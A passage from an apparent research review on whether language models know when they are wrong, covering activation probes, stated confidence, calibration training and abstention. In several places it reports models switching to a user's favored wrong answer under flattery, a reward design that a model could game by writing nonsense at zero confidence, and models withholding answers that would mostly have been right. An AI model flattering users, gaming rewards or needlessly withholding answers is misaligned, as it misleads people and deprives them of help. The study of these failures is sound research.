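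Across all the questions, a model's own activations had no reliable advantage over other models' activations in predicting its errors. Gemma was a partial exception, with a small advantage on factual questions. But Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' errors, which suggests that they simply represent questions well.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this test missed a real difference. The two models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math questions, so private information about whether Llama will succeed also helps predict whether Qwen will. To remove this overlap, they still trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

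The table gives the AUROC of the probe on a model's own activations minus the AUROC of the best probe on another model's activations. Each probe uses its best layer. The ranges cover four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

| Questions | All questions | Only where the models differ |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | −0.007 to +0.031 | +0.012 to +0.081 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | −0.012 to +0.024 | +0.031 to +0.045 |
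| Mintaka (facts) | −0.011 to +0.011 | +0.005 to +0.065 |
| MATH | −0.016 to +0.004 | −0.007 to +0.011 |
| GSM1K (math) | −0.029 to −0.009 | −0.145 to +0.015 |

Ashuach and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of their own correctness on factual questions but not on math problems. The advantage on facts first appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the model's layers and then grew. It may come from retrieving facts, since models have memorized different ones. The difficulty of a math problem may depend more on its structure, which is the same for every model.

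The private signal was very weak, even on factual questions. The published gains imply that a model's own probe had an AUROC of about 0.53 to 0.61 on the factual questions where the models differed. Those questions are also hard for any probe, because they tend to be near the limit of what each model knows.

The test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage because it uses only questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. In training, signs that Llama would succeed usually meant that Qwen would too, but on these questions they always mean that Qwen failed. Some of the gap therefore comes from extra mistakes by the outside probe. Those mistakes are still evidence that Llama's activations contain information specific to Llama, but the gap exaggerates how useful that information is. Someone monitoring a model cannot consider only such questions, and across all questions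 another model's activations worked about as well as the model's own.

### Recall and truth

A model may have private information about its answer without having information about whether the answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned. They distinguish two kinds of hallucination:

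- An unassociated hallucination has no strong link to the subject of the question. A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland".
- An associated hallucination comes from a real but misleading link. Barack Obama often appears alongside Chicago in training text, so a model may say that he was born there, although he was born in Honolulu.

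Chicago is the right answer to a prompt asking where Obama taught law. The model may use the same link between Obama and Chicago to produce both that true statement and a false one, such as that he was born there. If so, its activations could look much the same for both.

The researchers tested this with 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much the output distribution changed. They called the error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, which meant the model was relying heavily on what it had learned about that person, and unassociated if it was smaller. About 16% of Llama 3 8B's errors were associated.

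The table gives the AUROC of several methods for distinguishing each kind of error from correct answers. The consistency score in the last row measures how much five sampled answers agree.

| Method | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
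| Consistency of five answers | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

All three methods did well when the model had little to recall and poorly when it recalled the wrong thing. The probe outperformed the other two on associated errors, but its scores were still too low to rely on. Orgad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried to use probes to identify questions to which a model kept giving the same wrong answer.

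Associated errors, which probes tend to miss, matter more than their overall share suggests because they are most common for well-known people, whom users probably ask about more often than obscure ones. Cheang and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each person was. Almost all of Llama's answers about the least-known group were unassociated errors, and only 1% were associated errors. For the best-known group, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated, so nearly three in ten errors about that group were associated.

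The same difference appeared when the researchers trained Llama to refuse questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions that had led to such errors and about 30% of those it had answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors.

Some of this result is unsurprising because the researchers defined associated errors as those in which the model relied on the person's name at least as heavily as it usually does for correct answers, so the activations were likely to look similar to those for correct answers. They partly answer this objection by directly disrupting the activations at the name and at the last token, which affected correct answers and associated errors similarly. The probe's 0.69 is also clearly better than chance, so the activations may still carry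 some information about truth, or something correlated with it. But most of the probe's success on factual questions seems to come from detecting that the model has little to recall.

### Lies, flattery and repeated questions

Probes often lose accuracy on new kinds of questions, and researchers disagree about why. Models might represent truth differently in each subject, or they might have one general representation that a probe trained on a single subject fails to find. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that models have both general and subject-specific representations.

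One study trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B using true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. For example, "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true within its fictional world. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on and also worked well on the other four.

The probes almost completely failed to detect sycophantic lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To create examples, the researchers asked the model a science or math question, then asked it again with an invented biography in which the user claimed expertise and favored a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie, assuming that the model believed its first answer.

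The probes again scored about 0.55 when the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and counted true statements as lies because they broke the instruction. This failure is harder to interpret because the labels are reversed, so a probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would also fail. A probe trained on these reversed labels had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance, which suggests that it had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

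A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, including sycophancy. A general direction therefore exists in the activations, even though training on ordinary statements does not find it. To explain when a probe carries over, Ying and colleagues compared the weights of probe A with those of probe B, which they had trained on the new kind of data:

similarity = (w_A·Σw_B) ÷ √[(w_A·Σw_A) × (w_B·Σw_B)]

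Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the new data. This similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes carried over, compared with 56% for a measure that ignores the covariance.

The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' pre-sigmoid scores on the new data. The close fit is therefore less surprising than it looks, because if probe B is nearly perfect and probe A's scores closely follow it, probe A must do well too. Training probe B also requires labelled examples of the new kind of data, so users can't rely on the measure to foresee problems in situations that nobody has yet collected examples of.

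Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, seems to make the problem worse. Probes trained on four kinds of statement, excluding ethics, detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.74 in the 70B base model but only 0.62 in its chat version. Most of these probes also learned from ready-made statements, and Lee and colleagues found that a direction learned from such text could be useless on a model's own answers. Good results across five kinds of statement therefore do not show that a probe will catch errors in ordinary use.

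A conversation can change what a probe detects even when the question stays the same. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe on models' first answers to trivia questions and kept it fixed while a simulated user replied. Sometimes the user only asked the model to answer again. Other times the user said the model was wrong and supplied either the correct answer or a plausible wrong one.

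With Qwen2.5-7B, 81 of 200 answers were wrong both at first and after the user repeated the question. The probe's estimated probability that these answers were right still rose by an average of 0.38. In a follow-up test on questions the probe had not been trained on, the rise was 0.32. It occurred even when the model repeated its wrong answer word for word.

The estimate also rose when the user supplied the correct answer and the model adopted it, and it fell when the user talked the model out of a correct answer. We would expect these changes from a measure of truth, but not the rise on repeated errors. Tran concludes that the probe's estimate tracks the answer the model keeps. After the user argued for a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.65. P(True), which comes from asking the model whether its answer is true, kept an AUROC of about 0.86, so the answers had not become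 impossible to judge.

Llama 3 8B showed a smaller rise on repeated errors, but the pattern did not hold for four other models on questions outside the probe's training data. The experiment shows that a probe can come to favor whatever answer the model sticks to, but not that this usually happens. Either way, good results on first answers are not enough to justify using a probe throughout a conversation.

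### What probes add to output confidence

Output confidence is easier to obtain than a probe score. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 500 trivia questions, using seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They adjusted output confidence for answer length. The probes used activations from just before the answer or from one of its first few tokens.

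Output confidence had a higher AUROC than the probes in every model with at least 410 million parameters. The AUROCs were 0.76 and 0.66 for Pythia-6.9B, and 0.75 and 0.67 for Qwen2.5-7B. In models of about 1.5 billion parameters, the difference was about 0.02. The probes did slightly better in the two smallest models, but those models answered fewer than 14% of the questions correctly.

The comparison favored output confidence in one respect, because output confidence covered the whole answer while each probe used a single early position. Probes beat output scores when Orgad and colleagues placed them at the exact answer, and Obeso and colleagues found that probes did much better than output scores on long answers. Output confidence is therefore competitive with probes mainly on short factual questions.

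A probe can also be useful without beating output confidence, if it detects errors that output confidence misses. Roy and colleagues suggest combining the two but did not test this. In Kirin's results on the second set of logic puzzles, adding activations to token probabilities raised AUROC by 0.153, but by only 0.053 when the baseline also included facts about the question. A probe that seems to complement output confidence may only be adding information about how hard the question is.

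Unlike output confidence, a probe can give a score before the model writes anything. But in the four models above one billion parameters, these early scores had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.66, which is high enough for a rough first check but too low for deciding whether to trust an answer.

### Changing the activations

The tests so far show which activations correlate with errors, but not whether the model uses the information in them to produce its answers. Researchers can check this by changing the activations and seeing whether the answers change.

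Roy and colleagues used activation steering. They calculated the direction in the activations that separated right answers from wrong ones, then added or subtracted multiples of it just before the model began its answer. They tried six strengths in each of the seven models, and none turned a wrong answer into a right one.

This result is poor evidence against self-knowledge. Shifting a model's activations toward "right" cannot make it produce a birthplace it never learned. Similarly, people who know that they don't know something still can't supply the answer. The researchers also changed only one position and one layer at a time, and broader changes might have more effect. The result does count against the hope that a direction useful for detecting errors can also correct them.

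Ying and colleagues found small effects with a less demanding measure. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and measured the log-probability of a correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one kind of truth increased this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. The general direction may be useful for detecting falsehoods while having little influence on how the model chooses an answer.

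In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence that probes detect something involved in answering. They studied eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, mostly on factual recall questions. For each model, they trained a probe on last-layer activations to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly. They then damaged parts of the model and checked whether its accuracy and the probe's confidence changed together.

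In causal tracing, researchers run the model three times. The first run is normal. In the second, they erase the tokens that identify the subject, such as "Google Street View" in a question about who owns it. In the third, they erase the same tokens but restore the activation at one location to its value from the first run. If the right answer becomes likely again, that location probably carries information needed to produce the answer.

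Let m be the probability of the right answer and p the probe's confidence. If both depend on the same parts of the model, restoring a location should bring them back by the same proportion:

(m restored − m erased) ÷ (m normal − m erased) = (p restored − p erased) ÷ (p normal − p erased)

A location that brings the right answer's probability some fraction of the way back to normal, such as halfway, should bring the probe's confidence back by the same fraction. In most cases, this rule explained more than 60% of the variation across locations.

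Teplica and colleagues also switched off individual components and compared the effects on accuracy and on the probe. The two effects matched better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, though the fit typically explained only about a third of the variation. They conclude that largely the same parts of a model produce its factual answers and the uncertainty that the probe detects. This match would be less expected if the probe depended only on general features of the question, such as its topic.

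This fits the idea that probes detect recall. Erasing a person's name removes what the model needs to retrieve a fact about them, so it should worsen the answer and lower the probe's confidence. But this result doesn't show whether the probe can tell when the model has retrieved the wrong fact. The causal tracing analysis left out questions on which the model gave the right answer a probability of 5% or less. These include the cases where it was confidently wrong, such as a question about which instrument the jazz trumpeter Terence Blanchard plays. The researchers suggest that in some such cases, the probe's confidence may have followed the same path through the model as the wrong answer.

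## What a model says about its uncertainty and whether it acts on it

A model encodes uncertainty if a probe can predict from its activations that an answer is likely to be wrong. It states uncertainty if it reports low confidence when asked, and it acts on uncertainty by declining to answer, looking something up or asking for help. These usually occur together in people, because someone who doubts an answer can say so and hold back, but language models often show one without the others. For example, a model can encode signs that it will fail at a math problem, yet state 95% confidence and answer anyway. It can also decline to answer questions that it would have got right.

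### Asking for confidence

Users can get verbalized confidence by asking a model for a number from 0 to 100 or by having it choose from a list of phrases. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) showed each model a question, the possible answers and the answer it had already given, then asked it to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). Each phrase corresponds to the midpoint of its range, so "Likely" (60 to 70%) becomes 0.65.

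The confidence ratings a model states are usually too high. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) describes how these ratings cluster near the top of the scale however accurate the model is, and how tuning a model as a chat assistant pushes them higher still. Researchers have tried to correct this through prompting. Some ask the model to consider several candidate answers before it rates one. Others average the ratings from several answers, or combine ratings from prompts that urge more or less caution.

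How well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy also depends on when it is asked. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked models for their confidence before and after they answered. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on math problems, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.61 before the answer to 0.77 after it, and ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.21. The gains were smaller on factual questions. That makes sense because working through a math problem can reveal difficulties that weren't apparent from the question, while recalling a name involves few steps.

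Even when models stated their confidence after answering, their ratings left out some of the information in their activations. Kale trained linear probes on five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using activations recorded as each model processed the request for a rating. The probes' AUROC was higher than that of the stated ratings by 0.07 on math, 0.10 on factual questions and 0.15 on logic. The probes also had a lower ECE, but that comparison favors them because they were trained on answers marked right or wrong, and nobody had used such answers to adjust the stated ratings.

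### How a model forms its rating

A model is normally asked to rate its confidence after it has answered. It could work out the rating only then, by attending to the question and answer again, or it could compute something like a rating while processing the answer and retrieve it later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these two possibilities, mainly on trivia questions with the open model Gemma 3 27B.

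The analysis focused on the line break right after the answer and the colon at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its rating. The activations at the line break cannot reflect a request that comes after it.

The researchers steered the model by adding a direction that separated high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones. Steering at the line break changed the model's confidence rating most in layers 21 to 25, while steering at the colon had the most effect in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

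The researchers then swapped activations between questions. When they moved the line-break activation from an answer with a low confidence rating into a run with a high one, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two answers with high ratings had no such effect. The line-break activation therefore carries information about confidence and not just the content of the answer.

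A third test blocked attention between chosen positions. Preventing the colon from attending to the question and answer changed the rating about 10% of the time, no more than a control did. Preventing it from attending to the line break changed the rating about 21% of the time. Blocking the line break's access to the answer had a similar effect, but in earlier layers. This order suggests that the model gathers information about the answer at the line break and later passes it to the colon, a process the paper calls cached retrieval.

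The information probably doesn't travel only through the line break. With a longer prompt, blocking the link from the colon to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information traveled through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. The researchers accept that other mechanisms may contribute. They found similar results in Qwen 2.5 7B and on math and multiple-choice questions. Most of the tests also gave similar results in Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

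The stored information seems to be more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the line-break activations explained 38%. Changing the activations just before the answer, which determine its first token, had no effect on the rating. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues conclude that the rating reflects an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

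An evaluation of this kind can be inaccurate. The stated rating separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The additional information at the line break helps predict the model's rating of its answer, which is different from predicting whether the answer is right.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

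Miao and Ungar investigated why models' confidence ratings differ from their accuracy. They tested models from three families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on four datasets, using two separate prompts. One asked the model to solve a problem and did not mention confidence. The other asked it to rate its chance of solving the problem, but not to attempt it.

One study measured a model's accuracy on each question as the share of 50 sampled answers that were right. It then trained a linear probe to predict this share from the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score at layer 21 correlated with accuracy at 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state.

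The two probes used almost unrelated directions. The cosine similarity between their weights stayed below 0.04 in every layer, where 1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular and −1 means they are opposite.

A low cosine is weaker evidence than it may seem, because even two random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Cosine similarity also ignores how the dimensions of the activations vary together, unlike the measure that Ying and colleagues used. Miao and Ungar therefore also removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, and a confidence probe still explained 96% to 99% as much variation as before. When they instead removed the directions that best predicted confidence, an accuracy probe explained 72% to 96% as much as before. The strongest correlation they could find between the two sets of directions was 0.40.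 The model's rating and its likely accuracy are thus largely, but not completely, separate in the activations.

The relationship between the confidence and accuracy directions also depended on the prompt. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar did not use probe weights. They subtracted the average low-confidence activation from the average high-confidence one, and did the same for low and high accuracy. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the cosine similarity between the two directions reached +0.26. When a single prompt asked it to rate its confidence and solve the problem, the directions were strongly opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63.

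Miao and Ungar call this reversal "reasoning contamination" and suggest that activity related to effort on hard problems inflates the rating. Their experiment does not isolate reasoning as the cause, because the combined prompt asked for the rating first and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had done any reasoning. The instruction to do two tasks may have been enough to cause the reversal. In Kale's results, ratings given after an answer were usually better, which is evidence against a general rule that solving a problem spoils the rating. A safer conclusion is that the wording of a request can change what a rating means, so ratings from different prompts may not be comparable.

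Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to correct the rating:

1. They asked for ratings under eleven versions of the prompt, most of which urged some degree of caution or confidence. Subtracting the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ratings on the same question gave a steering direction.
2. They measured the average rating that each strength of steering produced.
3. For each new question, they used the probe to estimate the model's chance of success and chose the strength that would produce a matching rating.
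4. They averaged 50 steered ratings. The model solved the problem in a separate run without steering.

On MATH, this reduced ECE from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral 7B, and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The corrected rating is the probe's estimate, which steering makes the model state. Anyone who can steer a model can also read its activations, so they could show users the probe's score without generating 50 ratings. The drop in ECE also doesn't show that steering was necessary. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues lowered ECE in four larger models without changing any activations. They adjusted stated confidence with isotonic regression, the curve-fitting method described earlier, and ECE fell from between 0.16 and 0.27 to about 0.03 or less. But the adjustment could not improve the ranking of right and wrong answers, and AUROC stayed between 0.53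 and 0.60. A probe can improve that ranking, which is a better reason to use one than lowering ECE.

### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Another approach is to train the model to give better ratings. Developers commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't penalize wild guesses or encourage the model to express doubt.

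Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that the stated confidence counts too. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

reward = c − (q − c)²

A right answer stated with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%.

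The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected penalty is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

The part in brackets is smallest when q = p, where it equals p(1 − p). The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². If the model states its confidence accurately, an answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49, and an answer with a 50% chance has an expected reward of 0.25. The best policy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state its actual probability of being right.

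Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by writing nonsense and claiming 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues raise this concern about earlier methods that rewarded only calibration. Some proper scoring rules would also fail in place of the Brier penalty. With the logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, an answer with an accurately stated 50% chance of being correct would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. Nonsense at 0% confidence would get 0, so the model would get a higher reward for a deliberately wrong answer. The Brier penalty cannot exceed 1 and does not create this incentive.

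The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model often lacked information it needed. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty, and finally a numerical rating. The table compares these ratings with several scores for a model trained with the usual right-or-wrong reward. The last two columns give averages over six datasets that neither model was trained on.

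| Training and confidence score | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets AUROC | Other datasets ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reward, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Usual reward, probability of answer tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Usual reward, linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Usual reward, separate classifier model | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
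| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

With the usual reward, the model got 37% of HotpotQA questions wrong, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of its stated confidence was also 0.37, as we would expect if its confidence were almost 100% every time. RLCR removed nearly all of this calibration error and lowered accuracy only from 63.0% to 62.1%.

The improvement was mostly in calibration. The probability of the answer tokens was badly calibrated, but it separated right from wrong HotpotQA answers slightly better than the trained ratings did. On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR ranked answers best, but its ECE of 0.21 is too high for users to take its percentages literally. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to two contradictory answers to the same question. The probe's poor results are weak evidence about probes in general, because it used only the final layer,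 and other researchers have usually found a stronger signal in earlier layers.

RLCR training improves calibration more than asking a model to analyze its uncertainty does. On HotpotQA, writing such an analysis lowered the ECE of the model trained with the usual reward only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis, and it used fewer than half as many tokens when it skipped it.

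On math, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but its AUROC of 0.67 was well below the 0.78 of a separate classifier. Damani and colleagues matched the classifier by first fine-tuning the model on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis. But that version answered only 43.8% of questions correctly on other kinds of dataset, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. They suspect the fine-tuning made the model lose some of its earlier abilities.

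Later work extends RLCR. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier score but has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its final answer. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that RLCR scores one answer at a time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) addresses this limitation by training models to reason about a distribution of answers.

### From confidence to abstention

A well-calibrated rating is useful to a person who reads it, but a model that works with little supervision would also need to act on its own uncertainty. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues ran a four-phase experiment to test whether models do this when they can decline to answer. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model each answered 1,000 hard factual questions from SimpleQA, which the researchers had converted to multiple choice with four options.

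Phase 1 measured confidence before the models were allowed to abstain. Each model had to choose one of the four options. The researchers took the probability of its choice and calibrated it by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores for the options by a constant before turning them into probabilities. They chose the constant using 1,000 separate questions. They also asked each model for a verbal rating of its confidence.

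**Phase 2** repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry, although every question did have a correct answer. GPT-4o now abstained on 56.6% of them. The researchers fitted a curve that predicted abstention from Phase 1 confidence:

probability of abstaining = sigmoid(a − b × confidence)

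The model's implicit threshold is the confidence a/b, at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain. For GPT-4o, the researchers put this at about 77%, using a version of the formula that also included question difficulty. The coefficients they published for confidence alone imply about 56%, so the exact figure is doubtful. The slope is less doubtful, with a rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowering the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

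Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic, or how easily a search could find relevant text, which suggests the model was not reacting only to these features. But confidence was far from a complete explanation, since its pseudo-R², a rough counterpart to the share of variation explained, was only 0.11 for GPT-4o.

Phase 3 tested whether changing Gemma's confidence changes how often it abstains. The researchers took questions that Gemma had answered correctly and ranked them by the gap between its confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. They subtracted the average activation for 25 questions with small gaps from the average for 25 with large gaps, then steered Gemma by adding this difference to its activations or subtracting it from them on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained about 28% of the time without steering, 66.5% with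 the strongest steering toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering toward high confidence.

In a mediation analysis, 67.1% of the effect of steering came through probability shifting from the abstain option to the real answers. Another 26.2% came through changes in how the model converted a given level of confidence into a decision.

The first figure is less informative than it looks, because Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability. It therefore abstained exactly when the abstain option had more probability than every answer, so shifting probability from that option to the answers is almost the same as making the model less likely to abstain. The steering direction had a similar problem, because the researchers built it partly from the model's confidence in abstaining. Phase 3 is good evidence that this direction controls abstention, but the direction may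 represent willingness to answer as much as confidence in a particular answer. The Phase 2 results are less affected by this problem, because their confidence scores came from a test with no abstain option.

**Phase 4** prompted the models to judge their confidence silently and abstain if it was below an explicit threshold of T%, with T ranging from 0 to 100. The models abstained more often as T rose, and their Phase 1 confidence still helped predict when they abstained. But they did not apply the threshold exactly. For example, when GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it already abstained half the time at a stated threshold of about 46%.

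The prompt's wording also mattered. The original prompt had almost no effect on Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the top threshold. The results therefore show that Gemma can follow such an instruction, but it may not follow a user's own wording.

The table compares the four models. The weight in the fourth column is the number of threshold points needed to offset one point of confidence in Phase 4. A model that treated the two equally would have a weight of 1. The last two columns give the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones in Phase 1.

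| Model | Abstained in Phase 2 | Implicit threshold | Weight on confidence | AUROC, output confidence | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 1.80 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 38% | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 74% | 1.05 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 68% | 1.49 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Confidence predicted abstention in every model, but some models were much more cautious than others. Replacing one model with another could therefore greatly change how often a system declines to answer, even if the two models are about equally accurate.

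### Acting on confidence without knowing the truth

A model's confidence can govern whether it abstains while being a poor guide to whether it is right. Similarly, a driver with a faulty fuel gauge still stops for fuel when the needle is low, and moving the needle could make the driver stop sooner or later.

The models tested by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues were close to this situation. When GPT-4o could abstain, it withheld more than half of its answers, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Judging by its accuracy in Phase 1, around six in ten of the withheld answers would have been right. Steering Gemma to withhold two-thirds of its answers raised its accuracy on the rest only to 59.2%, from 53.7% when it answered nearly everything. Steering thus affected whether Gemma answered much more than it affected the accuracy of the answers it gave. Similarly,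 steering had failed to correct wrong answers in the experiments by Roy and colleagues.

The researchers also looked for information about correctness in Gemma's activations that its output did not reveal. They trained a probe to predict correctness from activations at the last token before the answer, the position they had used for steering. Its best AUROC was 0.59, compared with 0.62 for output confidence. They then tested whether the part of the probe's score not explained by output confidence and stated confidence predicted abstention. The AUROC was 0.51, about chance. Gemma's activations may contain further information about which answers were right, but this probe did not find it, and the researchers found no evidence of it in Gemma's abstentions.

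The probe's weak result may be partly due to how it was tested. The probe read the activations before the model had produced an answer, and other researchers have found a stronger signal at the answer itself. The wrong options were also designed to be plausible.

In all four models, stated confidence was worse than output confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet it improved predictions of whether a model would abstain, even after controlling for output confidence. Stated confidence therefore contained information that was relevant to the decision to abstain but apparently had little to do with accuracy.

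In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested eight models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of abstention. Later it saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know." The rating predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. For output confidence, the average difference was close to zero.

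Such a gap could arise even if the rating were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer rated below 70%, the rating predicts its decisions perfectly, even if it predicts correctness badly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the rating that output confidence could explain and tested the remainder. In the four models that did not reason before answering, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49.

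Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer, separate from any estimate of whether the answer is correct. Alternatively, the model might form a single, noisy estimate of whether it is right and use it for both the rating and the decision. The noise would then affect both, so the remainder would predict the decision but not the truth, as Kumaran found. In a few cases, the remainder was slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones, which is harder to explain by noise alone. Under either explanation, a high rating is better evidence that the model will stand by its answer than that the answer is correct.

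Activations showed the same pattern. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe at the token just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Some gap is expected because the model's own computations produce the decision, while correctness also depends on facts outside the model. The 0.94 is still striking because the model had not yet been asked to decide.

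For models that reason at length, stated confidence may still be the best signal available to users. It predicted correctness better than output confidence did in four of the seven combinations of reasoning model and dataset where Kumaran could compare them. This is probably because these models settle on an answer during their reasoning, so the probability of the final answer token is no longer a good measure of their uncertainty.

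### When abstention ignores the available information

Acting well on uncertainty also means considering how bad an error would be. Suppose a right answer scores one point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining scores zero. A model with probability p of being right should answer only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is about 9% when λ is 0.1 and about 99% when λ is 100.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) set the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt, at values from 0.1 to 100, and found that neither the models' stated confidence nor how often they abstained changed significantly. The unchanged confidence is reasonable, because a larger penalty does not make an answer less likely to be right, but the models should have abstained more as the penalty rose. Instead, they kept answering at high penalties and lost heavily. They would have lost much less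 if a simple rule had used their stated confidence to decide when to abstain.

By contrast, abstention did respond to instructions in Phase 4 of the experiment by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues. The prompt there stated a threshold, whereas a model given a penalty has to work out the threshold itself. A developer who wants abstention to reflect how serious errors are can avoid this difficulty by asking the model for a confidence rating and applying the threshold in ordinary software.

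In an extreme example, Llama 3.1 8B encoded whether a question had a definite answer but did not seem to act on that information. An informal experiment used 3,369 questions, about 1,000 of which had no definite answer, for example because they were subjective, hypothetical or about the future. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt distinguished these from answerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each kind of question, so guessing would give 50%. The model itself abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

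Llama also abstained on 641 of the 2,337 answerable questions (27%), so it was no more likely to abstain when a question had no answer than when it had one. On average, the unanswerable questions it answered were slightly further toward the "unanswerable" side of its activations than those it declined.

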